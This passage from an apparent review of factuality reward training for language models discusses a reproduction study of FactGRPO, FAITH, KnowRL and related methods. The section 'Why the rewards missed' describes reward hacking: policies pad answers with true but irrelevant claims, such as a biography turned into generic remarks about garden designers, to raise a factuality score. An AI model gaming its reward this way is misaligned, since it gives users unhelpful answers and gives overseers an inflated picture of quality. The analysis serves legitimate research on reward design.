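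No method significantly beat the untrained policy on TruthfulQA or SimpleQA. On long answers, only two gains were significant, both on biographies. FAITH had higher precision, but only because it answered requests for a biography with a few words. FactGRPO's F1@20 was higher by 0.017, but this gain is no longer significant if the target $K$ rises from 20 to 23.

The results on SimpleQA again depend heavily on the measure. The untrained policy answered 3.4 per cent of the questions correctly and 15.4 per cent wrongly, and declined the rest. FactGRPO answered 5.2 per cent correctly and 53.4 per cent wrongly. It had the best F score of the six policies on the benchmark's own measure, which averages accuracy over all questions with accuracy over attempted ones. But on the measure in *TruthRL*, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it scored −48.2, compared with −12.0 for the untrained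 policy.

### Why the rewards missed

FactGRPO's main term, $S/(1+T)$, looks like precision with a harmless 1 in the denominator. At equal precision, however, it favours length, so an answer with 8 of 10 claims supported earns 0.73 and one with 40 of 50 earns 0.78. Adding a claim with a probability $q$ of being supported changes the expected reward from $S/(1+T)$ to $(S+q)/(2+T)$, which is an increase whenever

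$$q > \frac{S}{1+T}$$

Adding a claim to the 10-claim answer raises its expected reward if the claim has more than a 73 per cent chance of being supported. The claims most likely to be supported are commonplaces, which need not be relevant to the question. FactGRPO has a relevance term, but it adds at most 0.1. The answer scores 0.83 with the full relevance bonus, and padding it with ten true but irrelevant claims raises the score to 0.86 even without the bonus.

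In one run, for example, the policy was asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. It replied that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The factuality term scored this reply 0.93. A plain admission of ignorance would have scored 0 because it contains no claims to check.

Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking. Their arithmetic proves that the incentive exists, but their training runs are weaker evidence that the policy learned to follow it. True but irrelevant claims appeared in 36 per cent of FactGRPO's biographies, the lowest rate among the policies that wrote long answers. The highest was 46 per cent. FactGRPO's reward also stayed almost flat during training. Chen, Asai and colleagues provide better evidence that policies learn to pad. Their policy trained on VeriScore wrote more general answers and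 lost 12.5 points on AlpacaEval.

The other rewards failed for different reasons. KnowRL's fact check looks up Wikipedia pages by title, which an open question doesn't supply, and its format check requires tags that the policy never wrote on such prompts. That left only the verdict on correctness to guide training. FAITH's reward accepts any answer that contains the answer key or is contained in it, so a fragment can pass. But FAITH's answers were already short before the reward was applied, because the supervised stage trained on short answers from question-and-answer datasets and cut biographies from 274 words to 3.

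This suggests a more general reason for the lack of improvement, which is that training barely taught the policies to earn their rewards. In the shared test, the reward stage changed accuracy on short questions by no more than 0.7 points for any method. FactGRPO had already fallen to 23.6 per cent on TruthfulQA after its supervised stage, so its reward can't have caused most of the loss. When Amatya and colleagues scored the answers with the methods' own rewards, the untrained policy scored higher on FLAME's reward than the FLAME-trained one. We can learn little about a reward's effect from a policy that hasn't learned to earn it. The experiments therefore can't fully separate the effect of this weak training from the effect of rewards that favour the wrong things.

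### How much weight the null result can bear

Amatya and colleagues report several limits to their study. They trained each method once, on an 8-billion-parameter model, and updated only adapters, which are small sets of added weights. They gave FactGRPO about a tenth of its published training and predicted beforehand that its gain would fall well short of the published one. They left out FAITH's retrieval stage, which accounts for most of that method's published improvement of about ten points. They wrote to all five teams about discrepancies between papers and code, but by the time of writing only the FAITH team had replied, supplying missing training data and confirming that it had lost one of the original configurations.

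Chen, Asai and colleagues also tested a reward based on FactGRPO's approach and found that it cut false claims in long answers from 61.9 to 40.6 per cent. It was a rival to their own reward, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate its success. With enough training, the reward can probably reduce false claims, whatever it does to the rest of the answer. The reproduction is better evidence against the claim that factuality training has no drawbacks, and against trusting any one of these methods as released.

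The measurements are also unreliable. Amatya and colleagues rechecked the biography claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of a web search. Precision fell by about 20 points for every policy that wrote long answers, and FactGRPO moved from slightly below the untrained policy to significantly above it. The choice of evidence thus affected the scores more than any training method did.

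Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed that a claim was or wasn't supported, VeriScore was right about 97 per cent of the claims it had accepted but only 65 per cent of those it had rejected. A reward built on it would penalise many true statements, most likely those with little written about them. A language model's relevance labels had the same weakness. People confirmed 99 per cent of its "relevant" labels but only 55 per cent of its "irrelevant" ones, so the automatic count probably overstates the amount of padding.

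### What a separate check buys

In these studies, fact checks most consistently help by preventing the factual errors that preference training can introduce. ArmoRM's rankings lowered a policy's accuracy on TriviaQA, ordinary DPO made biographies less precise, and an LLM judge's ratings increased false claims. In each case, adding a fact check, or using one instead, removed most or all of the harm. Improvements over the starting model are less certain, and many come from saying less or abstaining more, though that can greatly help a user who would otherwise have believed a false answer.

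When a reward checks claims against an external source, a developer can also see which claim failed, read the relevant passage and correct the source. Switching from web search to Wikipedia changed the verdict on 27 per cent of the untrained policy's biography claims, with no new preference data or retraining of a reward model. However, the verifier is usually a language model and may override the evidence it receives, as many judges did when an answer key contradicted them.

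The designer now has to set numbers for tradeoffs that labelers used to settle by choosing an answer. FactAlign asks for up to 100 supported facts, TruthRL penalizes an error as much as it rewards a right answer, and RewardAgent counts one fact check as equal to one point of preference. These numbers are easier to inspect and dispute than the weights of a reward model, but they don't cover everything. The fact check can't judge relevance, so FactGRPO goes back to a preference model, an LLM judge that picks between two answers, to stop a policy from writing about garden designers in general.

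Some value judgments are built into unexpected technical settings. Developers normally treat the KL penalty as a safeguard against drift, but in the all-or-nothing design it also helps determine how much detail answers keep and how often the policy risks answering.
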